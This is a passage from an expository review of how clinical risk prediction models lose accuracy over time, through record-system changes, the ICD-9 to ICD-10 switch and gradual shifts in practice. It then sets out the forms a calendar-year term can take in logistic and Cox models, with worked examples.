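If the developers had added a year term, γ × year, to the raw model, it would have added the same amount to the log-odds of every patient treated in the same year. The ranking of those patients, and therefore the AUROC within that year, would not have changed. The year term could have corrected the average predicted risk but not recovered the information in the missing heart rates.

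Letting the weights vary with the year doesn't help either, because the product of the year and item 211 is also the same for every patient treated in a given year after the switch. Estimating β₂, the separate weight for item 220045, requires patients with MetaVision records and known outcomes. Once a hospital has enough of them, it can estimate β₂ by ordinary refitting without the date. Nestor and colleagues did not use the year as a predictor in any model, so this conclusion comes from the arithmetic and not from their results.

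A date might still have a limited use in a model trained on records from both systems, because an empty field means something different after the switch. Before it, an empty field could be informative, since doctors are less likely to order a test for a patient who seems well. Afterwards the old fields are empty for everyone. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in when and what staff record while the patients and their diseases stay the same. It can also happen without new software, as in 2004, when one item for mean arterial blood pressure suddenly became more frequent at the Boston hospital.

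A developer could separate the two meanings of an empty field by adding an indicator of which system produced the record. This indicator would be more exact than the calendar year if a hospital changed systems mid-year.

### What a single hospital can show

The figure of 0.29 comes from the worst year of the worst-affected model, at one hospital after one change of software. At a death rate of 7.4%, the study includes about 1,600 deaths, or fewer than 150 a year, so the AUROC for any one year is imprecise. Chance is still unlikely to explain the deterioration, because all four models got worse after the software change and grouping reduced the drop in every one.

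A more important limit is that nobody in the experiment linked the new identifiers to the old ones. A hospital running a live model would have a good chance of noticing that every patient's heart rate had disappeared, and could then make that link. So 0.29 is best read as the effect of leaving the inputs unmapped, not as a forecast of how a typical software change affects a maintained model.

Death in intensive care may also be unusually easy to predict. In the 2018 paper, the Glasgow coma scale (a score of how responsive a patient is) gave an AUROC above 0.77 by itself while staff recorded it. A random forest trained on clinical groups from only 1,982 patients in 2001–2002 predicted deaths in 2012 with an AUROC of 0.74, and with 220 patients it reached 0.69. The 68 broad groups might protect a model less well if it predicted a rarer condition from many weak predictors.

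The groups apply only to this database, so a hospital with different software would need to draw up its own with clinical advice. Merging measurements can also discard useful differences between them.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10 in a single day

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the standard set of codes for diagnoses. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM, a version of its ninth revision, to ICD-10-CM, a version of its tenth. Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019), in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*, note that the country had used the tenth revision to code causes of death since 1999. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, found that 99.8% of diagnoses on private insurance claims used ICD-10-CM codes in October 2015.

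The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, mainly because a new code can contain details that an old one left out. Pregnancy codes now include the week of gestation, and codes for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, often include the affected part of the body. For this disease, *Model-Based Algorithms for Detecting Peripheral Artery Disease Using Administrative Data* found only one old code with an exact counterpart, the code for an unspecified form. A conversion table cannot supply a detail that the old code lacked, so such a code has many possible translations.

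Codes can also merge. A doctor using ICD-9 could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate diagnoses, while ICD-10 combines them in a single code. Only 5% of ICD-9 codes have a one-to-one match in ICD-10.

Grouping codes can help here too, but only if each group keeps the same meaning. Ellis and colleagues followed more than 18 million insured people from 2010 to 2017 and compared three ways of grouping codes. None of the World Health Organization's 19 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, jumped by 20% or more in October 2015. In two finer systems, with 127 and 282 categories, about 16% of the categories did.

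In the 127-category system, which the government uses to adjust payments to insurers, recorded heart attacks rose by 132% at the switch because the system began to include a common type that it had previously left out. This type is identified by blood tests when the electrocardiogram lacks a particular pattern. The 282-category system already included it and showed no meaningful change. In the 127-category system, recorded diabetes with chronic complications also rose by 92%, while recorded diabetes without complications fell by 19%.

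A model that used the payment system's heart-attack category as a predictor would apply the category's old weight to more than twice as many patients. After some jumps, the trend also changed, because doctors took a year or more to start using certain new codes. A single correction made in late 2015 would therefore have become inaccurate by 2017.

### Models that lost accuracy and models that did not

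Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a neural network to predict heart failure and stroke in insured Americans with coronary artery disease. They used data up to the end of 2013 for training, then tracked the model's AUROC month by month. It declined slowly at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015, even though the researchers had converted every old code with the official conversion tables and kept only the first three characters of each code, which reduced the number of distinct codes from 6,629 to 1,474 in one of their datasets. Despite the conversion, some codes became at least twice as frequent after the code set was replaced.

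The timing fits the code change, but the study design leaves some doubt about the cause. The date is that of the prediction, and the model used only earlier records. A patient whose prediction fell in October 2015 had a history coded almost entirely in ICD-9, so the model's input could have included few of the new codes.

Lee and colleagues also tried to make the old records more useful by giving more weight to earlier patients whose codes resembled those recorded after the switch. In predicting heart failure a year ahead, a model trained only on three months of new records had an AUROC of 0.58, while one that also used the reweighted old records reached 0.66. The advantage over using the old records unweighted was much smaller, so most of the gain came from including the old records at all.

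Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, examined a newer database from the same Boston hospital, covering 2008 to 2019. They trained a separate model of death in hospital for each year and tested it on all the others. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch to ICD-10, and models did worse on years from the other cluster even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters. This is only limited evidence that the switch itself caused the drop, because the database gives only an approximate year for each admission, and other changes in care around 2015 would produce the same two clusters.

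Models of suicide risk held up better. Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, tested logistic regressions that the same research network had built from visits between 2009 and mid-2015 at seven American health systems. The models estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or death within 90 days of a visit. For attempts, the researchers used only visits after the switch, about 6.4 million of them, and compared the results with the original ones:

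| Outcome and type of visit | Original AUROC | AUROC in later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, after a mental health visit | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Attempt, after a general medical visit | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Death, after a mental health visit | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Death, after a general medical visit | 0.833 | 0.804 |

The model was well calibrated for most patients but not for those at the highest risk. Among mental health visits above the 99.5th percentile of predicted risk, it predicted attempts after 17.4%, but attempts followed only 12.0%.

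The models for attempts lost no accuracy in ranking, although the recorded diagnoses had changed a good deal. The share of mental health visits by patients with a recorded personality disorder rose from 6% to 16%, and the share by patients with a recorded anxiety disorder rose from 62% to 80%. The models probably kept this accuracy because they used broad diagnoses, such as any depressive disorder, and combined them with prescriptions, hospital stays and earlier attempts, which the new codes affected less or not at all. Using five years of history probably helped too, because even in 2017 a patient's record could contain three years of ICD-9 codes.

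Coding of the outcome may also have changed. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* cites research showing that hospitals coded self-harm more completely and accurately after the switch. If so, some of the apparent stability could come from better outcome coding that offset a loss elsewhere.

The new codes probably do not explain the decline for suicide deaths. Death certificates had used ICD-10 all along, and every type of coded diagnosis in the death models was also in the attempt models. Walker and colleagues suggest that the original models may have fitted chance patterns in a rare outcome, and the new test included only 356 deaths. They also point to a depression questionnaire that supplied about a third of the death models' predictors. Doctors now used it more than twice as often, so having a score on record may no longer have identified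 the same kind of patient.

Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) followed a self-harm model for longer at four large health systems. The model was trained on visits from 2009 to mid-2015. Its AUROC was originally 0.851, and it stayed between 0.840 and 0.849 on 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019. New models built for each year did no better, with AUROCs from 0.790 to 0.853. By 2019 the five years of history the model used consisted mostly of ICD-10 codes, so the long history alone can't explain the model's stability.

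These were research models, and a model in live use may behave differently. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of 77,973 patients in which a suicide model's predicted risks were wrong early in its use and recalibration corrected them.

*Risk adjustment performance of Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities* examined an earlier change of codes in Canada and also found little loss of accuracy. Two standard lists of serious illnesses predicted death about equally well in ICD-9 and ICD-10 hospital data. Like the suicide models, these lists combine many codes into broad conditions, which suggests that careful grouping is often enough to keep predictions accurate when the conditions are familiar and the outcome stays the same.

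### Better maps, and inputs made of text

Recent work on mapping treats the conversion tables as a starting point. In *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, researchers assigned old and new codes to shared variables and inspected how often doctors used each code over time. A sudden jump in October 2015 suggests that a variable's meaning has changed, and this check needs no outcome data. Many research databases instead convert all records to a common vocabulary, so that one model can run on several databases. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* warns that errors in this conversion may reduce a model's accuracy.

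Another option is to build new groups around the new codes. *Development and Assessment of a New Framework for Disease Surveillance* describes a system that can assign one ICD-10 diagnosis to several items, which keeps details a single category would lose. The extra detail helps less with records from before 2015, which don't contain it.

*Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (2021) proposes giving a model the written description of each item instead of its identifier, which can avoid some of the mapping. In MIMIC-III, for example, the heart drug nitroglycerin has the identifier 222056 in MetaVision and both 30049 and 30121 in CareVue, but the descriptions are "Nitroglycerin" or "Nitroglycerin-k". A small language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and similar descriptions should produce similar lists. Unlike concept matching,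 this needs no fixed vocabulary. The researchers tested the method across hospitals by training models on MIMIC-III and applying them to a database of other American intensive-care units, and vice versa. They did not test it across a dated switch from one record system to another.

Text descriptions can help a model after codes change only if they stay recognisable and keep the same meaning. They could link two identifiers for troponin, but they would not show that a more sensitive test had replaced the old one.

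The next change of codes will be to ICD-11. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) finds that models trained to assign codes from one ICD version to clinical notes do not transfer to other versions. Training on several versions together improved accuracy, especially for rare codes. The study did not cover risk prediction, but it gives developers a reason to keep records from before and after a switch.

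## How fast do models lose accuracy when practice changes gradually?

The software change in Boston emptied a model's inputs almost at once. Most changes in medicine are slower. In most studies of these slower changes, models kept ranking patients well for years, but their predicted risks moved further from the observed rates.

The 2021 review by Guo and colleagues covers 15 studies that tried to protect a clinical model against drift. All 11 studies that measured calibration found that it worsened. Only 3 of the 12 that measured discrimination found a loss, and all three used data from the same Boston hospital. Two of the three are Nestor and colleagues' studies of the software change. The nine that found no loss each covered several hospitals. The review probably overstates how often models decay, because it includes only studies that applied a remedy, and researchers have little reason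 to try a remedy on a model that still works.

### Seven models on the same veterans

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions in each year up to 2012. The models, which included several kinds of logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, predicted acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that began during the hospital stay.

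The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By 2012, a model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have predicted 24% more cases than occurred, an error that grew by about 2.4% a year. The real gap was probably wider because later patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would have raised their predicted risks.

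The group's second study used the same seven methods to predict death within 30 days of admission, training the models on VA admissions from 2006 and testing them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Again, every model kept its ability to rank patients by risk. Calibration held steady for the neural network and worsened for the other six models, though less for the random forest and L2-penalised regression, which shrinks all the weights toward zero.

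Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, attributes the drift in the two studies to different causes. For kidney injury, overprediction rose in every model as the outcome became less common, and changes in the relation between predictors and outcome coincided with growing differences between the models. For mortality, the cause was the changing mix of patients. Neither the death rate nor the predictors' weights had shifted enough to explain the drift.

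EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, lost calibration much faster. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%. The ratio of predicted to actual deaths therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.7, yet the AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without any steady decline. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may explain both the fall in deaths and the rise in predicted risk, since they save lives and also make surgeons more willing to operate on older and sicker patients, whom the model scores as high-risk.

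### Why the regressions drifted more

The mortality study is easier to explain. In a basic logistic regression, each one-unit increase in a predictor changes the log-odds of the outcome by the same amount. If the true relationship doesn't follow this pattern, the fitted weights are a compromise that suits the mix of patients in the training data.

Suppose the true risk of death is 5% for patients under 65, 5% for those aged 65 to 79 and 20% for those aged 80 or over. A regression that treats the three groups as equal steps, fitted to 1,000 patients, gives the predictions in the third column.

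| Age group | True risk | Regression's prediction | Patients in training | Patients later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 5% | 3.5% | 400 | 200 |
| 65 to 79 | 5% | 8.0% | 400 | 700 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 17.0% | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths that occur | | | 80 | 65 |
| Deaths the regression predicts | | | 80 | 80 |

The regression predicts the right total number of deaths for the first 1,000 patients but 23% too many for the later 1,000, though nobody's true risk has changed. A random forest can give each age group its own rate, so with enough data it would predict 65 deaths. A regression with a separate weight for each group would do the same, but this would be hard to set up by hand for dozens of predictors and all their combinations.

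The L-2 penalty probably also helped because it shares weight among related predictors, so the predicted risk changes less when one of them becomes more common.

The kidney-injury result is harder to explain, because no model's training data can show how a relation changes afterwards. One possible explanation is that a random forest averages many trees that rely on different predictors, so a single outdated relation affects only some of them, whereas a regression applies an outdated weight in full to every patient who has the predictor. Davis and colleagues did not test this.

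The advantage of flexible models does not hold everywhere either. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmission in which a logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence, had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were too extreme. A flexible model can also learn chance patterns in its training data, which make its predictions worse for all new patients, not only later ones. This problem is less likely in the VA studies because they used national data. With fewer patients, the methods could easily rank in the opposite order.

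### Four outcomes in one Boston hospital

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) compares outcomes within a single hospital, using MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston database. Its intensive-care data all come from MetaVision, so the software change of 2008 does not affect them. The researchers trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from three later periods, the last being 2017–2019. Four hours after admission to intensive care, the models predicted death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the start of mechanical ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

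The old models lost little accuracy on death and ventilation, more on long stays, and most on sepsis, where their AUROC in 2017–2019 was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those years. Changes in how common each outcome was do not fully explain these losses. Long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2% of patients and sepsis fell from 12.7% to 10.6%, but ventilation also rose, from 10.2% to 11.4%, and the old models still predicted it almost as well as newer ones.

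The researchers translated the sepsis result into a ward of 100 new patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, with an alert for anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%:

| Trained on | Used on patients from | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

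After about nine years without an update, the model misses one more patient with sepsis and raises seven more false alarms in every 100 admissions. The extra false alarms matter little if each leads only to a blood test, but much more if each leads to a course of antibiotics.

Some of the loss may have been sudden. The predictors included the identifiers of earlier diagnoses and procedures, and the switch to ICD-10 happened between the training period and the last test period. Guo and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They also could not tell whether the sepsis model declined steadily or in a single step, because the database places each patient only within a three-year range.

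They also tried training methods designed to prevent the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, regardless of when they were treated. One alternative gives more weight to whichever period the model predicts worst. Others train the network to represent patients from different periods in the same way, in the hope that patterns that stayed constant from 2008 to 2016 will still hold in 2017. Another version added up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 to the training data, without their outcomes, so that the network could adapt to the new patients' characteristics.

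None of these methods reliably beat ordinary training on the same years. Some did slightly better and some slightly worse, and when the researchers used the data to choose how strongly to apply each method, the chosen setting was usually too weak to have much effect. One reason may be that these methods work best when only the patients' characteristics change. If the rate of sepsis or its relation to the predictors changes, making old and new patients look alike does not give the model the new relation. Adding the 2011–2016 data to ordinary training helped more, raising AUROC by up to 0.049 over the model trained on 2008–2010 alone.

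### Looking for shifts in 1,010 tasks

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, scanned a broad set of common outcomes, whereas researchers tend to study outcomes they already suspect of drifting. Their data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They used the previous 30 days of claims to predict whether each of 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures would occur in the next three months. They treated each outcome in each year from 2015 to 2020 as a separate task, except that the scan for diagnoses began in 2017.

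For each task they trained one logistic regression on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, and tested both on current-year patients whom neither model had seen. They called the task shifted if

AUROC of the current model − AUROC of the previous model > 0.01

and if the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

A simpler check is whether last year's model scores worse this year than it did last year. Ji and colleagues ran this check too. It flagged 72 tasks, of which 35 were not shifts by the main test, and it missed 61 of the 98 that were. The check can miss a shift because an outdated model's score may hold steady if the task becomes easier. For colonoscopy, the 2019 model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did far better. The share of people who had the procedure had dropped from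 1.2% to 0.8%, and those who still had it were easier to identify.

The 98 shifted tasks make up 9.7% of the total. Of these 98, 62 fell in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary care, and 32 of the 36 earlier ones involved laboratory results. Several of those 32 shifted because laboratories changed the formula they use to estimate, from a blood test, how well the kidneys filter blood. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the data replaced the MDRD formula with CKD-EPI. The database stored results from the two formulas as different items, so Ji and colleagues had treated a low result from each as a different outcome. A model trained in 2017 could correctly predict that a patient would have a low result in 2018 and still be counted as wrong, because the laboratory had used the other formula.

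When the researchers merged the six kidney-filtration outcomes into one, the shift disappeared. The merged outcome's rate stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% every year, and the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients.

Other shifts reflected a real change in how predictors related to the outcome. In 2019, the share of people who had a specialist consultation as a hospital inpatient fell from 0.52% to 0.35%, but among people with congestive heart failure it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Medicare, which no longer paid for such consultations and covers many people with heart failure. Merging codes could not fix that model, because heart failure had become a much weaker predictor of a consultation.

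The researchers found a shift in at least one subgroup for 93.0% of the tasks. To find subgroups, they labelled each patient by whether the old or the new model had predicted better, trained a decision tree to identify the patients for whom the old model was worse, and tested both models on new patients selected by the tree. The result is good evidence that an average can hide a problem in some group, but 93.0% is a poor estimate of how many models need replacing, because the search looked for the worst-affected group each time and the tree could use the outcome to define it. One such group might be people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, whom no doctor can identify when the prediction is made.

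The 9.7% figure has the opposite weakness. The test compares models only one year apart and requires a difference of more than 0.01, so it would never flag a model that lost 0.005 of AUROC each year, even though the loss would reach 0.05 after ten years. The test also uses only the AUROC, so it would miss overprediction like that in the VA hospitals.

### A score in use for five million veterans

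The VA also uses a risk model in routine care, the Care Assessment Needs score, which ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the version that the VA began using in January 2019, a logistic regression built on 2016 data. They recalculated the score for every veteran in primary care each December from 2016 to 2020 and followed the outcome into the next March.

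| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Patients with the outcome | Patients in the top 10% of scores with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14% |

The model's performance barely changed for three years. When the pandemic began, fewer veterans went into hospital and the model abruptly predicted about 25% too many events. The falling rate of kidney injury alone would have taken nine years to produce an error that large in the same hospital system. The AUROC stayed stable, but calibration became worst among the patients with the highest predicted risks, whom the VA most wants to find.

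Kolla and colleagues estimate that the model wrongly flagged 18,288 more veterans as high-risk in 2020 than in 2016. Most of that increase occurred because fewer veterans had the outcome while the number flagged stayed fixed. The model's ability to find the right people barely changed. In both years, the top 10% of scores contained about 48% of all the veterans who went on to have the outcome. If that share had been exactly the same in 2020 as in 2016, 14.4% of flagged veterans would have had the outcome in 2020, compared with the actual figure of 14.3%.

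The list still matters because a VA quality measure tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020. Some of them no doubt benefited from the visit, but the measure by then covered a less sick group.

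The researchers also compared the model's inputs across the years. Nineteen had shifted markedly, and most depended on contact with the health service, such as office visits, telephone consultations, days in hospital and the presence of recent laboratory results. Diagnoses and prescriptions barely changed. When the researchers rebuilt the model without the shifted inputs, it drifted just as much, which again suggests that the fall in the outcome rate was the main cause.

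### Where the loss is slow and where it is fast

Models that predict death seem to lose accuracy more slowly than many others, at least in ranking patients by risk. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, used 107,653 admissions to intensive care at 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten versions on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 had 0.878. The loss averaged about 0.003 for each additional year between training and testing, far too little for Ji and colleagues' yearly test to detect.

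The best of the ten models was trained on data from 2013 and scored 0.881. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 2013 patients resembled those of 2018 especially closely. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since each year supplied only about 10,000 patients and the scores of the 2013 and 2017 models differ by less than 0.003. Errors in predicted length of stay fell more steadily as the training data became newer, but using 2017 data instead of 2008 data reduced the average error, about 2.7 days, by only about two and a half hours.

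These results cover ranking and length of stay. The study does not report the calibration of the ten models on 2018 patients, and there is reason to suspect that it drifted. APACHE IV, an older formula that Hong Kong's hospitals have used since 2007, overestimated deaths there from 2008 to 2018 even though its AUROC was 0.875, not far below the best new model's 0.907.

Death means the same thing from year to year, whereas sepsis, a long stay or an inpatient consultation depends partly on what doctors decide, what they record and what insurers pay for. This difference fits most of the evidence, but the Boston model for starting mechanical ventilation held up well even though ventilation is also a doctor's decision. The rate of death can also change quickly, as it did after heart surgery, so a model's predicted risks can be inaccurate even when the meaning of its outcome stays the same.

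The type of predictor probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. The Hong Kong model used 66 inputs, mainly age, vital signs, blood results and the reason for admission, and a low blood pressure indicates about the same danger in 2018 as in 2008. The Boston models added thousands of indicators for past codes, prescriptions and tests, which depend on local habits. But the two studies also differ in country, number of hospitals and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the predictors. The VA score gives further reason for caution, since removing its least stable inputs did not reduce the drift.

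How fast a model loses accuracy depends most clearly on the measure, because calibration usually worsened while the AUROC held steady. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a calibration intercept of 0.321 without retraining and 0.034 with weekly retraining. If the slope were still 1, an intercept of 0.321 would mean that a child with a predicted 20% chance of admission actually had a chance of about 26%.

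An error of that size does harm only if it changes a decision. Decision curve analysis measures the effect on decisions by counting the patients a model flags correctly and subtracting a penalty for each false alarm, which depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel one correct alert. By this count, the old Boston sepsis model's benefit falls by more than a third, from about 4 net correct alerts per 100 patients in 2008–2010 to about 2.5 in 2017–2019. By contrast, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium (sudden confusion) at different hospitals, found no loss of clinical usefulness on the decision curves. The AUROCs stayed stable, although calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium.

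## In what forms can a model be given the date?

The studies of gradual drift mostly found models that still ranked patients well while their predicted risks moved away from the observed rates. A year term corrects for this by raising or lowering the predicted risk of everyone seen at a given time. In a Cox model, the kind behind QRISK3, it goes into the exponent:

risk by year t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + γ(d − d₀))

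In a logistic regression it joins the other terms:

log-odds of Y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + γ(d − d₀)

Here d is the date of the prediction, in years, and d₀ is a reference date, such as the midpoint of the data. In the Cox model, exp(γ) is the hazard ratio per calendar year, the factor by which the event rate changes from one year's patients to the next year's when their other predictors are the same.

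The date stays fixed at the moment of prediction, although event rates may keep falling during follow-up. This does no harm if the trend is steady. If rates fall by 4% every calendar year, a patient's rate t years after the prediction is 0.96^t times what it would otherwise be, and the estimate of S₀(t) already includes this fall.

### From one extra weight to many

The review by Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, gives a general equation in which every weight can depend on the date:

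log-odds of Y = β₀(d) + β₁(d)x₁ + … + βₖ(d)xₖ

The forms in use differ in which weights may change and how freely:

- A straight line lets only β₀ change, by the same amount each year. It costs one extra weight.
- A curve also changes only β₀, but adds a squared term, a logarithm or a spline, which joins short curves smoothly.
- A separate category for each year gives each its own value of β₀. Nothing links neighbouring years, so a patient's predicted risk can jump between 31 December and 1 January.
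- An interaction adds a term such as δ(d − d₀)x₁, so that the weight of one predictor rises or falls steadily.
- A varying-coefficient model makes every weight a smooth function of the date. Developers can estimate these functions with polynomials, splines or kernels, which estimate the weights for each date mainly from patients seen around that time.

In 2018, Jenkins and colleagues described a straight-line term for calendar time as arguably the simplest way to deal with calibration drift, but they knew of no health model that had used one for that purpose. They had also found no use in health care of coefficients that vary with calendar time.

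The richer forms can capture a change in the relation between predictors and outcome, which a change in β₀ cannot, but they need more data. For example, giving each of 20 predictors a separate weight in each of ten years requires 200 weights instead of 20.

Season needs its own terms. If a model received the month as a number from 1 to 12, December and January would be eleven steps apart. Developers therefore usually treat the time of year as an angle and use its sine and cosine:

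a × sin(2πd) + b × cos(2πd)

If a is 0 and b is 0.2, the odds of the outcome are about 22% above their typical level on 1 January and 18% below it at the start of July. Other values of a and b can move the peak to another date, and adding faster waves such as sin(4πd) allows a shorter, sharper season. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) uses waves with periods of a year, a month, a week and a day, and adds a straight line for the trend. Seasonal terms cause no difficulty in a new year, because next January has the same sine and cosine as last January.

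### What happens after the last year of data

The trend has no such protection. The following example is illustrative. Suppose developers build a Cox model from patients seen between 2000 and 2010, and the hazard ratio is 0.96 per year, the figure that Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, estimated for cardiovascular disease in England. A patient seen in 2005, the midpoint of the data, has a ten-year risk of 12%. For a patient seen in 2015 with the same characteristics, including the same age, the risk is

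1 − (1 − 0.12)^(0.96¹⁰) = 1 − 0.88^0.665 = 0.081

or about 8.1%. By 2025 the exponent has fallen to 0.442 and the risk to about 5.5%. The prediction drops below 10% a little less than five years after the midpoint, so a doctor applying a 10% threshold would routinely offer a statin to the patient seen in 2005 but not to the one seen in 2015.

The table shows what other forms of the year term predict for the same patient.

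| Form of the year term | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Straight line | 12.0% | 9.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Curve that bends slightly upwards | 12.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Curve that bends slightly downwards | 12.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Separate category for each year | 12.0% | 9.9% | no value | no value |
| Decision tree with a final split just before 2010 | 12.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
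| Straight line, with the year fixed at 2010 | 12.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

One curve adds 0.002 × (d − 2005)² to the straight line's log-hazard, and the other subtracts it. Between 2000 and 2010 their event rates differ from the straight line's by no more than about 5%, which chance could easily produce in a small dataset. By 2025 one curve predicts almost five times the risk of the other, so a curve that fits past data better can predict future risk less accurately.

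An interaction between the date and a predictor also extrapolates. In QRISK3, atrial fibrillation multiplies the event rate by about 2.4, which is a weight of 0.875 on the log scale. If that weight fell by 0.04 a year from 2005, the multiplier would be 1.6 in 2015 and 1.1 in 2025. From 2027 it would be below 1, so atrial fibrillation would lower the predicted risk.

A model with a category for each year has no weight for 2015. Some software stops with an error, while other software sets every year's indicator to zero, which in many models means the reference year. If the reference year were 2000, the patient seen in 2015 would get a risk of 14.5%, the highest in the period.

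A decision tree splits patients by questions such as "was the prediction made after mid-2009?". Everyone seen after the last split date goes down the same branch, so the tree applies its estimate for the last years of training data to all later patients. Random forests and boosted trees do the same because they combine many such trees.

How a neural network extrapolates is harder to predict. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), such a network becomes linear almost immediately outside the range of its training data. The slope depends on what the network learned at the edge of that range, so a flat 2009 and 2010 could outweigh a decade of decline. The slope can also differ between patients. Smoother units don't remove the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and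 colleagues, 2026) reports that a network of GELU units, a common smooth type, moved away from the true values on both sides of the training range, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

### Fixing the year at the last one observed

Developers can avoid extrapolation by entering 2010 for every patient seen later. This assumes that the trend stopped in 2010, when the data end. If the trend continued, the fixed prediction of 9.9% would be about 22% too high in 2015 and 80% too high in 2025. If it stopped, predictions from extending the straight line would be 18% too low in 2015 and 45% too low in 2025. A compromise is to extend the line for a year or two and then hold it level, which limits the error in either case.

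Fixing the year turns the term into a constant, which developers could merge into S₀(t), dropping the date from the formula. The date still helps during training. Suppose average body mass index rises over the decade while heart disease becomes rarer for other reasons. Without the date, the fitted model will link part of the fall in heart disease to the higher body mass index and give that predictor too small a weight. Including a year term accounts for the trend and leaves the other weights closer to their proper values.

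If a ten-year risk model has a separate category for each year of entry, the estimate for the last year can be based on little follow-up. Patients who entered the QRISK3 study in 2015 had at most a year of follow-up, so a category for 2015 would depend on events in that first year and on the assumption that the same hazard ratio applies to the other nine. A straight-line trend gives a more stable estimate because it uses patients from every year.

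### Why a year term leaves the ranking alone

As in the Boston example, a year term without interactions cannot change the order of patients seen on the same date. To prove it, take two such patients, A and B, and write L for the sum β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ. Let f(d) be the year term in any form, whether line, curve or category. In a logistic model the difference between their log-odds is

(β₀ + L_A + f(d)) − (β₀ + L_B + f(d)) = L_A − L_B

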